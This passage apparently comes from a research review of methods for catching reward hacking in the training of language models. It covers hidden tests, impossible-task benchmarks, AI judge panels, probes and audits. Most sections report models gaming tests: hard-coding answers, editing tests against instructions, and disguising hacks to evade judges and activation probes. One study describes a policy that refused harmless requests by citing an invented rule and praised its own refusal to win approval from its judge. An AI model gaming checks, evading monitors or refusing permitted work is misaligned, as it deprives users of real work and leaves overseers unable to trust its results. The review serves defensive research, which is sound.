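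Two of the hard-coding attempts failed even the visible tests and would have earned no reward. Counting only programs that pass those tests will therefore underestimate how often agents try to hack.

The AI judges did better on these problems. Over the Codex and Claude Code submissions, GPT-5 missed no known hacks on the unambiguous problems and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which contained an adjustable parameter. GPT-4.1 made no errors on the unambiguous problems. On the ambiguous ones, GPT-5 missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two legitimate programs. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case that the judge had not seen. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added very little because a good judge already caught the clear cases, and they left the tests out when they later tested more models.

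The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The comparison of judges included only twelve confirmed hacks. The reviewers also looked mainly at programs that some check had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every method missed would probably have been counted as honest. The judges' clean record is therefore weak evidence that they share no blind spots with the other checks. The file-edit check found Gemini's altered script, but it also flagged the five deletions in the table, which look like habitual cleanup after a task.

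Gabor and colleagues still see a use for hidden tests as a cheap first filter. Hidden tests are also less exposed to prompt injection, in which text inside a submission gives instructions to the judge. For comparison, they cite Anthropic's figures for a set of coding tasks prone to hacking, where Claude Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests in 5% of cases and triggered Anthropic's classifier in 14%. Anthropic published no check of either method against verified cases, so the classifier's extra flags could be hacks that the tests missed or false alarms.

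### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the visible tests so that they contradict the written specification, instructs the agent to follow the specification, and counts every pass as cheating. This avoids having to tell hacks from bugs. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. Each version has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software.

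GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%. Some agents edited the tests despite an explicit instruction not to. Others obeyed but wrote code that recognised the test or behaved differently when called a second time.

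More recent models still cheat on such tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench version. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (22%), while the stronger Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and the weaker Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. No model passed a conflicting task, which a single special case can't satisfy.

Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests. Cheating on the SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, and most of the few remaining passes came from code general enough to cope with unexpected tests. But the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved honestly. Making the tests visible but read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, though not from writing special cases. The practical reason for splitting a test suite is that the agent needs some visible tests to find its mistakes, and the developer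 needs some hidden ones to check that it did not simply fit the visible set.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that *EvilGenie*'s result about judges holds for larger software. Judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but on SWE-bench tasks Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Some agents broke the specification and defended this as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the excuse. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge this result and agree that contest problems are probably easier to judge.

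Better judges may have narrowed the difference, but the newer evidence comes from the easier setting. In Ghosh's experiments, Sonnet 5.5 as the judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. Fixed rules that looked for things like edited tests and test answers copied into the solution caught 27 cheats. All the cheats were plain special cases in contest problems. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, which covers 54 types of exploit in 517 recorded runs, finds that judges detect more hacks when they can compare runs than when they see only one. Hidden tests could be worth more on large software tasks, where a lone judge misses more, but *EvilGenie* compared the two methods only on contest problems.

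One objection to impossible tasks is that some of the "cheating" is arguably helpful. Gabor and colleagues point out that an agent that corrects a wrong test disobeys an instruction but may be doing what a developer would want. They also found much more hard-coding on their nine ambiguous problems (44% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4) than Zhong and colleagues report for the same models on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks (roughly 0% and 5%). They suggest that models are more willing to hard-code a valid answer than a wrong one. With nine problems, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

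Agents also cheat less when they can stop and flag a task for a person. When Zhong and colleagues gave them this option, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This fits the earlier argument that credit for stopping reduces the gain from gaming, although the agents here received no reward for stopping.

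### Strict evaluators kept out of the reward

A developer can also hold out a second grader instead of a second set of tests. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward came from standard test software that a submission can manipulate to report a pass. A strict evaluator, which did not affect the reward, ran the same test inputs in an isolated process and compared the outputs itself.

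In one set of runs, the system prompt described three known ways to manipulate the test software. In all four models, the pass rate under the training evaluator rose while the pass rate under the strict evaluator stayed near zero. Telling the models not to use these methods delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. In a second set, the models had learned about the test software from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, and the prompt did not mention hacking. The two pass rates again diverged in all four models.

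Hu and colleagues count a program as a confirmed hack only if it passes the training evaluator, fails the strict one and contains one of the three known hacking methods. They require the third condition because the strict evaluator may fail a program for unrelated reasons. However, some programs by the Qwen models passed the strict evaluator mainly because they had hard-coded the test cases, which works under any evaluator that uses the same inputs. New inputs would have exposed those programs, so a developer needs to hold out test inputs as well as a grader.

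The hacks also spread to models that had not been trained to produce them. Hu and colleagues gave other models, as reference material, ten programs that one of the trained models had written for different problems and the training evaluator had accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced confirmed hacks in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. It is therefore useful to check programs strictly before adding them to a shared memory, as well as before rewarding them.

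In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in training data. In their environment, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can solve the puzzle, change the puzzle or change the file that checks the answer. The reward depends on that file, while an exact check of the original puzzle is kept out of training. When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to hack the reward.

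The researchers then took the models that had not begun hacking and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, selected because they passed the visible check. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks. In the reinforcement learning that followed, several of the models began hacking, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking 96% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B still did not hack. When the researchers used the exact check to remove the hacks from the fine-tuning data, the Qwen model's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

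The hacking carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Among its programs that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards. An AI judge identified the hacks by looking at each program and both sets of tests, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of people. The researchers did not count hacks from the gap between visible and hidden test results because, they warn, ordinary bugs and incomplete solutions also produce such a gap.

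An exact outside check can also show when a policy begins to hack. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened verifiers and also scored every output with an exact one. Training against one of the weakened verifiers led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repeat of the experiment. Few real tasks allow an exact check, so in practice hidden tests have to be used instead.

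### What makes a hidden suite useful

Hidden tests drawn at random from an existing suite cannot cover anything the suite misses. If 30% of a problem's tests are held out but none of the tests use large inputs, a program that returns 0 for large inputs passes both the visible and the hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues suggest asking an advanced model to write a more complete suite before splitting it.

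Another remedy is to draw the hidden tests from a different distribution. In *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests check each feature of a program separately, and the hidden tests combine features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might cover selecting, joining and grouping records one at a time, while a hidden query needs all three. Across 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. In one flagrant case, a 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of memorised test inputs.

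However, the gap in *SpecBench* is harder to interpret than the gap in *EvilGenie*. Features that work separately often fail together even in software written without cheating, and smaller models had larger gaps, so part of the measured "reward hacking" is probably limited programming skill. Tests from a new distribution are better at showing whether the program works, but failing them is weaker evidence that the agent cheated.

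Hidden tests offer no protection if the agent can find the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines training tasks built from real software projects, in which hidden tests determine the reward. Developers usually build such a task by copying a whole project and resetting it to an earlier date, which can leave the later fix in the copy. An agent that finds and submits this fix passes every hidden test, because the fix is correct. Training then reinforces the search for leaked answers. Several public training environments have had leaks of this kind, and according to *Avalon-M1* (2026) one returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback.

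Leaks can inflate scores considerably. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, closed off project histories and restricted internet access on a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor took these measurements itself, and part of the fall may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

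Because a copied answer passes hidden tests, researchers have to detect the copying itself. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant opportunities to cheat in text-based games and use fixed rules to record whether an agent takes them. This method needs no hidden tests or judge, but it detects only the planted hacks. Across 21 games and 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. One planted opportunity was a file containing the solution. Three models never opened it, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 56% of trials. A model's rate for one kind of hack did not predict its rate for another. For example, GLM-5.1 read an opponent's leaked instructions in 60% of trials but opened the solution file in only 10%. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same method to command-line tasks by leaving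 either the solution or the held-out tests where the agent can access them.

A hidden suite also becomes less reliable with use, even if nobody leaks it. If a suite of ten yes-or-no questions reports only the number of right answers, anyone can recover all ten within eleven submissions by changing one answer at a time. Picking the best of many attempts also inflates scores. The best of 1,000 sets of random guesses on 100 such questions will score about 66%. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a partial remedy in *Science* called the reusable holdout, which compares a result on the open data with the result on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst receives the hidden result with random noise added, and the number of such answers is limited. This lets analysts reuse hidden data many more times, but the proof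 concerns statistical estimates from randomly drawn data. A developer who puts hidden tests in the reward uses them far more heavily than an occasional check would. Five passes over the data with sixteen samples per prompt means 80 queries of each problem's tests.

### From finished models to training

Most of these benchmarks test models after training, when passing earns no reward. *EvilGenie*'s agents had not trained against its hidden tests and did not know about them. Its results therefore show how well hidden tests catch hacks by agents that had no chance to adapt to them, whereas training favours hacks that pass the tests.

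A low rate of hacking in a finished model is also weak evidence that training will keep it low. Codex hard-coded answers on one of *EvilGenie*'s 145 unambiguous problems. In *Countdown-Code*, a similarly small share of hacks in the fine-tuning data was enough for reinforcement learning to produce a model that hacked almost every time. Measured rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions.

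Comparisons between finished models can suggest that training affects how often models exploit shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with large differences between styles of training. But developers rarely publish how they graded their models in training, so we can't tell from such a comparison whether hidden tests caused a low rate.

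Testing the same model before and after training gives better evidence. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b on hackable coding tasks and tested them on *ImpossibleBench* tasks before and after. They found that earlier training in good character did not prevent the models from learning to hack. To measure the value of hidden tests this way, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, include hidden tests in the reward for only one, and score both with a grader not used to train either.

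## Training experiments with several AI judges

AI judges caught nearly every known hack in *EvilGenie*, but the agents had not been trained against those judges. If a judge has a flaw that ordinary answers never trigger, a model trained against it can learn to exploit that flaw in most of its answers.

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes one such run, found by accident in a set of 16 (four models, each with four mixtures of rewards). The small model Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and earned a reward whenever OpenAI's GPT-4o decided its answer matched the reference answer. Its scores barely moved for about 400 steps. Then its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of questions it never trained on, rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps.

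The model had not learned new facts. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference answer, down from 8.0% before training. About 85% of the answers that GPT-4o accepted did not contain it. (The post does not explain why GPT-4o accepted so many fewer answers in this sample than on the training curve.) Training had changed the presentation of the answers, which were now longer and had headings, bullet points, bold type and an invented background section.

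The SimpleQA questions were new to the model, but the same judge graded the answers, so they did not add a new layer of defence. When Su had the judge grade the same answers five times, it gave 95–97% of them the same verdict every time, so a jury of five GPT-4o calls would have accepted nearly the same answers as a single call.

To check that layout was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to answers from models that had not learned the exploit, and told it not to change the content. The judge's acceptance rate rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. GPT-4o could have corrected some answers while reformatting them, and the post reports no check for that. Su later switched to a much shorter judging prompt and has not seen the exploit since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt helped unless there were many later runs, because the exploit had appeared in only one of 16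 runs. At that rate, ten runs in a row would be free of the exploit about half the time even if the new prompt made no difference.

### Why independence decides what more judges add

Suppose that three judges each miss 20% of hacks, and the developer rejects an output if any of them objects. If the misses are independent, 0.2³ = 0.8% of hacks get through. Now suppose that a tenth of all hacks fall in a shared blind spot, where all three judges accept everything. Each judge still misses 20% overall, so it must miss about 11% of the hacks outside the blind spot. The share that gets through is then

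0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1%.

Adding two more judges of the same kind would reduce this to 10.0%, and adding more than two would not reduce it further. Each judge has the same error rate in both cases, so a developer who tests the judges one at a time cannot tell which case applies.

About 99% of the hacks the panel misses come from the blind spot. As training reinforces these hacks, the panel's miss rate rises from 10% towards 100%, even though the judges haven't changed.

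Many judges return a score instead of a verdict, and developers often average the scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging can and cannot remove. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. (A judge may also be generous or harsh on a whole prompt, but that does not affect which answer wins.) If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

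σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

A panel of J judges with correlation ρ is therefore equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten to 1.8, and an unlimited number to only 2. In an audit of real models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

The paper's main guarantee concerns a developer who draws K answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. On average, the true quality of that answer falls short of the best of the K by at most

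2√(2v log K),

where v is the variance of the averaged error if the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose that each judge's error has a variance of 1 and the developer draws 16 answers. The limit on the loss is 4.7 with one judge, 2.4 with four independent judges, and 3.8 with four judges worth only 1.5. Searching harder weakens the guarantee. With 256 answers instead of 16, each of these limits rises by 41%.

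The guarantee is demanding. It requires large errors to be at least as rare as under a bell curve with variance v. An exploit that wins top marks for a worthless answer can violate this condition, even if it is so rare that it hardly affects the variance measured on ordinary answers. The answers must also come from a fixed source. If the search instead reacts to earlier scores, the errors must still meet the same bound given everything the search has already found. Afrin and Shihab state that when this condition fails, the result does not cover a policy that keeps adapting to its judges in training. The result is best read as a limit on what averaging can do under mild pressure.

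They also prove that no one can detect the judges' shared error from their scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were two points better. Disagreement among judges measures only the errors on which they differ, which averaging tends to cancel. A developer who sends only disputed outputs to a person will therefore miss the errors that all the judges share. Moya and colleagues proved that evidence of a single verifier's errors has to come from outside it, and this result extends theirs to a panel.

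If the developer compares the panel with one noisy outside measure of quality, the noise looks like an error that all the judges share. Comparing it with two measures whose errors are unrelated removes this distortion, but in practice this takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a panel on mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers, and the resulting limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

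Earlier experiments with reward models had similar results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that ensembles reduce overoptimization, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Afrin and Shihab report that reward models that already differed before fine-tuning made better ensembles than models that came to differ only during it. Some kinds of failure could still be exploited in every model in the ensemble.

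### Average, minimum or vote

The rule for combining judges matters when a hack fools some judges but not all. The table below uses the three judges from the earlier example, with the added assumption that each wrongly rejects 10% of good work, independently of the others.

| Rule | Hacks accepted, independent misses | Hacks accepted, shared blind spot | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must accept | 0.8% | 10.1% | 27.1% |
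| Two of three must accept | 10.4% | 13.1% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three judges to accept is the same as taking the minimum of their verdicts. This rule is far stricter on hacks when the judges err independently, but most of that advantage disappears when they share a blind spot, while just as much good work is wrongly rejected. A developer who doesn't know how much the judges' errors overlap may therefore reject good work without getting the protection they expect.

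Averaging the judges' pass-or-fail verdicts gives a hack a reward of 0.2 on average, the same as one judge would give, whether or not the judges miss the same hacks. Averaging helps only because a trick that fools a single judge earns a third of the reward instead of all of it. A trick that all the judges miss still earns the full reward.

Taking the minimum of numerical scores also protects against one judge scoring a hack far too high. If three judges give a hack 10, 5 and 5 and all give an honest answer 6, the hack has the higher average but the lower minimum. The drawback is that the harshest judge determines the result, even when that judge is wrong.

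Afrin and Shihab compared these rules on real answers and found no clear difference between them. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the minimum score gave a correct answer for 13 problems, as did choosing by the average with a deduction for disagreement. The plain average gave correct answers for 12, and the judge that had done best beforehand for 9. However, the five-judge average was right 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge was on average (interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the score of its chosen answer was less inflated. The small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the comparison could have detected only large differences between rules.

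### What a jury passes on to the policy

Training puts more pressure on judges than choosing among finished answers does. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 runs to train two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, against single judges and against a jury. The models had to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Most of the judges saw no reference answers. One of these judges, at its default setting, accepted many wrong answers, and the models it trained never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter settings, and the strictest accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

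Under a strict judge, the models stopped answering whole categories of questions that they could answer. The clearest case was the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 such questions in the training set, but one strict judge rejected 11 of the answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals that it could previously name, none of which had appeared in training. It continued to name the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for the former states 94% of the time, so it had not forgotten them.

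A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, did no better. The jury rejected 11 of the 12 known training answers for one model and 10 for the other. After training, the Qwen model refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama model 95%. Yet the jury was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, by a standard measure. It failed because its members' errors overlapped. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

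The loss would not have shown up in overall accuracy or in the share of questions the model declined. Models trained with strict judges declined no more often than models trained with equally strict random rejections, but they declined different questions. Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by copying one judge's rejections and changing only the verdicts on the 12 training answers. At a more lenient setting, Llama declined 5% of the questions about unseen capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

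These errors are rejections of good answers, whereas reward hacking depends on judges accepting bad ones. For accepted wrong answers, the evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. A wrong answer that only one judge rewards has little influence on new questions, about 9% of its influence on the training questions. The figure rises to 26% when errors the judges share are included. Much of the shared error came from the form of the answer or the kind of question. A policy can learn to prefer long answers and apply that preference everywhere, but a reward for one wrong date teaches it little about other dates.

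The result is evidence against strict juries more than against juries in general. Random rejections at the same level of abstention also made the models lose many former-state capitals, so strictness alone explains part of the loss. A looser jury rejected only 2 of the 12 known answers for one model and 4 for the other. The researchers did not train with it, but single judges that rejected two or fewer removed at most 12% of the category. The tasks were short factual questions, and it is uncertain whether whole categories disappear in the same way when a model writes essays or programs.

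Yue and Vance also tried grading without a judge. They sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and, if at least 20 agreed, rewarded the model in training for giving that answer. On average this worked about as well as an answer key, and the models kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. It did worse for a model that was confidently wrong too often, and choosing the agreement threshold still required some labelled questions.

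### Exploits that work on judges the policy never met

A developer may keep one judge out of training and use it to check the result. In the rubric study from the first section, a held-out panel of stronger judges exposed much of the hacking. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a stronger outside judge rated a hack favourably.

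Researchers trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies against the small judges and had the larger model evaluate the policies. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Policies trained against these reached nearly the highest possible reward, but their scores from the larger model eventually fell. Making the small judge bigger delayed this but did not prevent it. Other small judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring. When policies were trained against these, their scores from the larger model rose along with their reward, which would ordinarily count as success.

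The researchers read the outputs and found that the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had stopped doing the tasks. It refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule that forbade them, marked its response as finished and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The larger judge still approved these responses after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the pattern. The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark called Arena-Hard by comparing pairs of answers. On creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the figure was only 39%, and policies based on two other models did not reach comparable results.

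The way a training judge learns to match an outside judge seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues trained a small judge on a larger judge's scores without showing it the larger judge's reasoning, it agreed with the larger judge almost as well as a judge trained with that reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But policies trained against it fooled only that judge, not the larger one. Training against a judge that has learned to reason like the outside judge may teach the policy to exploit the outside judge's weaknesses. GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, but it comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, so its weaknesses may not have been independent either.

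Policies trained with rubrics still hacked in much the same way as policies trained without them. The larger model wrote specific criteria for each request, and a 14-billion-parameter judge used them to score answers without written reasoning. The criteria raised the untrained judge's agreement with the larger model from 42 to 61, and the trained judge's from 88 to 90. A rubric can therefore make a judge more consistent on ordinary answers without making it harder to exploit.

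*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) measured how far evasion carries over between judges from different developers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw that let a program replace the tests meant to check it. A much larger Qwen model served as the judge, and Qwen3-4B lost reward whenever the judge flagged a hack. In most runs, Qwen3-4B learned to hack anyway. It increasingly surrounded its hacks with explanations and with printouts that looked like test results.

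In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The researchers then gave the same outputs to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, none of which had been used in training, and their accuracy fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The estimates are imprecise because there were only three runs (the interval for GLM 5.1 is 12% to 48%). All four judges also used the same prompt, which may have given them a common weakness. Even so, most of the evasion the policy learned against one judge worked on the others, so a vote among the four would probably have recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

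The same experiments included graders whose errors no policy could learn, because Wong and colleagues created them by reversing 10% or 30% of the true labels at random. These artificial graders suppressed hacking at least as well as realistic ones that had equal or higher accuracy before training. With 10% of labels reversed, the average reward was about 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so honest work was rewarded more, as the deterrence condition requires. A realistic judge can start with a similar gap in reward and lose it as the policy learns which hacks the judge misses.

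Before training, all four judges performed about equally well on a fixed set of examples. During training, the more capable judges lost less accuracy, and the policies trained with them solved more problems honestly (19.4% with GLM 5.1 and 12.7% with the Qwen judge). Letting the judge reason first helped the Qwen judge but made GLM 5.1 worse. A developer comparing judges would therefore do better to test them on outputs from late in a trial run, when the policy has already adapted, than on a standard benchmark.

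### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, but a policy usually exploits only one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a developer can predict which weakness the policy will exploit first by measuring, before training, how often the policy already gives each kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepts that kind. They call the product of these two rates "exposure". If a policy gives near-empty answers 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of them, a training step with 256 outputs will contain about three rewarded near-empty answers.

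They tested this on mathematics problems with seven judges that compared each answer with a reference. The 14 patterns they studied included near-empty answers and stock phrases that normally introduce an explanation. The policy almost never produced any of these by itself (19 times in about 175,000 responses), so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce them at chosen rates. Policies learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 they first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's error rate would have been right in 6 of those 12 runs, and predictions based only on the policy's own tendencies in 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, recorded their prediction in advance and were right every time.

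A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of its resistance to exploitation. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one run for the original. A specialised judge with only half a billion parameters accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it within 300 steps. Against known tricks, one hardened judge can work better than a panel of general ones. However, when Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, a different pattern took hold in all four runs. Exposure had correctly predicted the new pattern in three of them.

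Each run used one judge, but a developer could use the same measure to choose a second. Suppose that pattern A makes up 2% of outputs and pattern B 0.5%. The first judge accepts A 60% of the time and B 50% of the time, so a step of 256 outputs contains about 3.1 rewarded examples of A and 0.6 of B. The developer adds a second judge that accepts A only 5% of the time but accepts B on exactly the same problems as the first. If both judges must accept, A falls to at most 0.3 rewarded examples per step, while B remains at 0.6. In the experiments, the time until an exploit took hold was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so the policy will probably discover B first, about five times later than it would have discovered A with the first judge alone. The less often both judges accept the same bad answer, the longer the second judge delays exploitation. This method works only for patterns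 the developer has thought to test, and the planted patterns may be cruder than those a stronger policy would find.

In these experiments, policies exploited judges only on problems that they rarely solved honestly. On such problems, an accepted hack is often the only rewarded output in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Wong and colleagues found the same tendency in programming tasks that used no judge. Every run on the hardest set of problems learned to hack, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set. Adding problems that the policy can solve may therefore reduce hacking under any panel of judges, because honest work would earn more of the reward.

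### Penalising hacks or filtering them out

When a judge flags an output as a hack, the developer can reduce the output's reward or drop it from the update. Dropping it seems gentler because the policy never receives a penalty that it could learn to avoid, but this also removes a training signal that would discourage hacking.

Suppose a GRPO group contains eight hacks and eight honest attempts. The tests accept every hack but only two of the honest attempts, and each accepted output earns a reward of 1. The judge catches six of the eight hacks. If the developer filters those six out, the average reward of the remaining ten outputs is 0.4. The two missed hacks are each 0.6 above it, so the update makes hacking more likely. If the developer keeps the caught hacks and lowers their reward to −1, the group average is −0.125. Each missed hack is now 1.125 above the average and each caught hack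 is 0.875 below it. These differences sum to −3 across the eight hacks, so the update makes hacking less likely overall.

The danger of the penalty is that a hack the judge misses now scores two points more than one it catches, which gives the policy a strong incentive to produce the kinds of hack that escape. Under filtering, missed hacks still earn a reward, but caught ones have no effect, so the contrast is weaker.

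Wong and colleagues found that whether filtering or a penalty worked better depended on the kind of grader. They tested AI judges and probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of hacking in the policy's internal activations. When a probe's verdict lowered the reward, policies learned to shift those activations so that the probe no longer detected the hack. Filtering prevented this completely, although some policies still found hacks that the probe had never been able to detect. With AI judges, filtering had no advantage over a penalty.

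Light or infrequent penalties had little effect, and policies learned to hack without needing to evade the grader. Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but also led to more evasion of the probes. At the heaviest setting, where the penalty grew with the grader's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers, in forms that kept the penalty low.

Wong and colleagues used these findings to redesign the graders for two other tasks. They flagged outputs on weaker evidence, used a more capable judge and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. In medical conversations, where a policy could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, the improved judge reduced this behaviour by 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the flaw. In short biographies, where a policy could earn more by inventing details, the improved judge reduced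 the hacking by 86 points. A redesigned probe with filtering reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had detected 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those the policy produced once hacking became common.

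## Training experiments with random and targeted audits

The judges in the previous section scored every output, and policies learned which hacks the judges missed. A developer who uses audits instead must decide how many outputs to audit, which ones, and what reward to give those that fail. Three experiments published in 2026 varied these choices during training. Their results for random audits seem to conflict, since random selection worked about as well as targeting in one, failed almost completely in another and nearly eliminated hacking in the third.

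### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* used answers to chat prompts to test Becker's idea that harsher penalties can make up for less frequent audits. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a small reward model from the same family graded its answers. For audits, they averaged the scores of two larger reward models (8 billion parameters each) and treated the result as the measure of true quality. They called the amount by which the small reward model's score exceeded the audit score "rent".

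Unaudited answers kept their ordinary score, while audited answers received the auditor's score minus a fine for each unit of rent above a tolerance. The tolerance exempted 90% of the policy's answers from before reinforcement learning. The researchers audited 2%, 5% or 20% of answers at random and set the fine at 50, 20 or 5 per unit respectively, so the expected fine was always 1 per unit.

The audits fed the auditor's scores into training, so those scores were no longer a neutral measure of the outcome. The researchers therefore had two judges from an unrelated model family compare each final policy's answers with the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of comparisons that the final policy won, averaged over two or three runs of 600 steps.

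| Condition | Answers audited | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% |
| Random audits, fine of 50 | 2% | 67.2% |
| Random audits, fine of 20 | 5% | 70.9% |
| Random audits, fine of 5 | 20% | 71.4% |
| Random audits, no fine | 5% | 68.0% |
| Targeted audits, fine of 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% |
| Auditor scores every answer | 100% | 75.7% |
| Lower score of two small reward models | 0% | 61.4% |

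With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability (interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits. The researchers attribute part of this to noise. They trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Unlike most versions of GRPO, RLOO does not divide this difference by the standard deviation. The lowest difference was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −1.3 without audits, so a few heavily fined answers dominated the updates when audits were rare.

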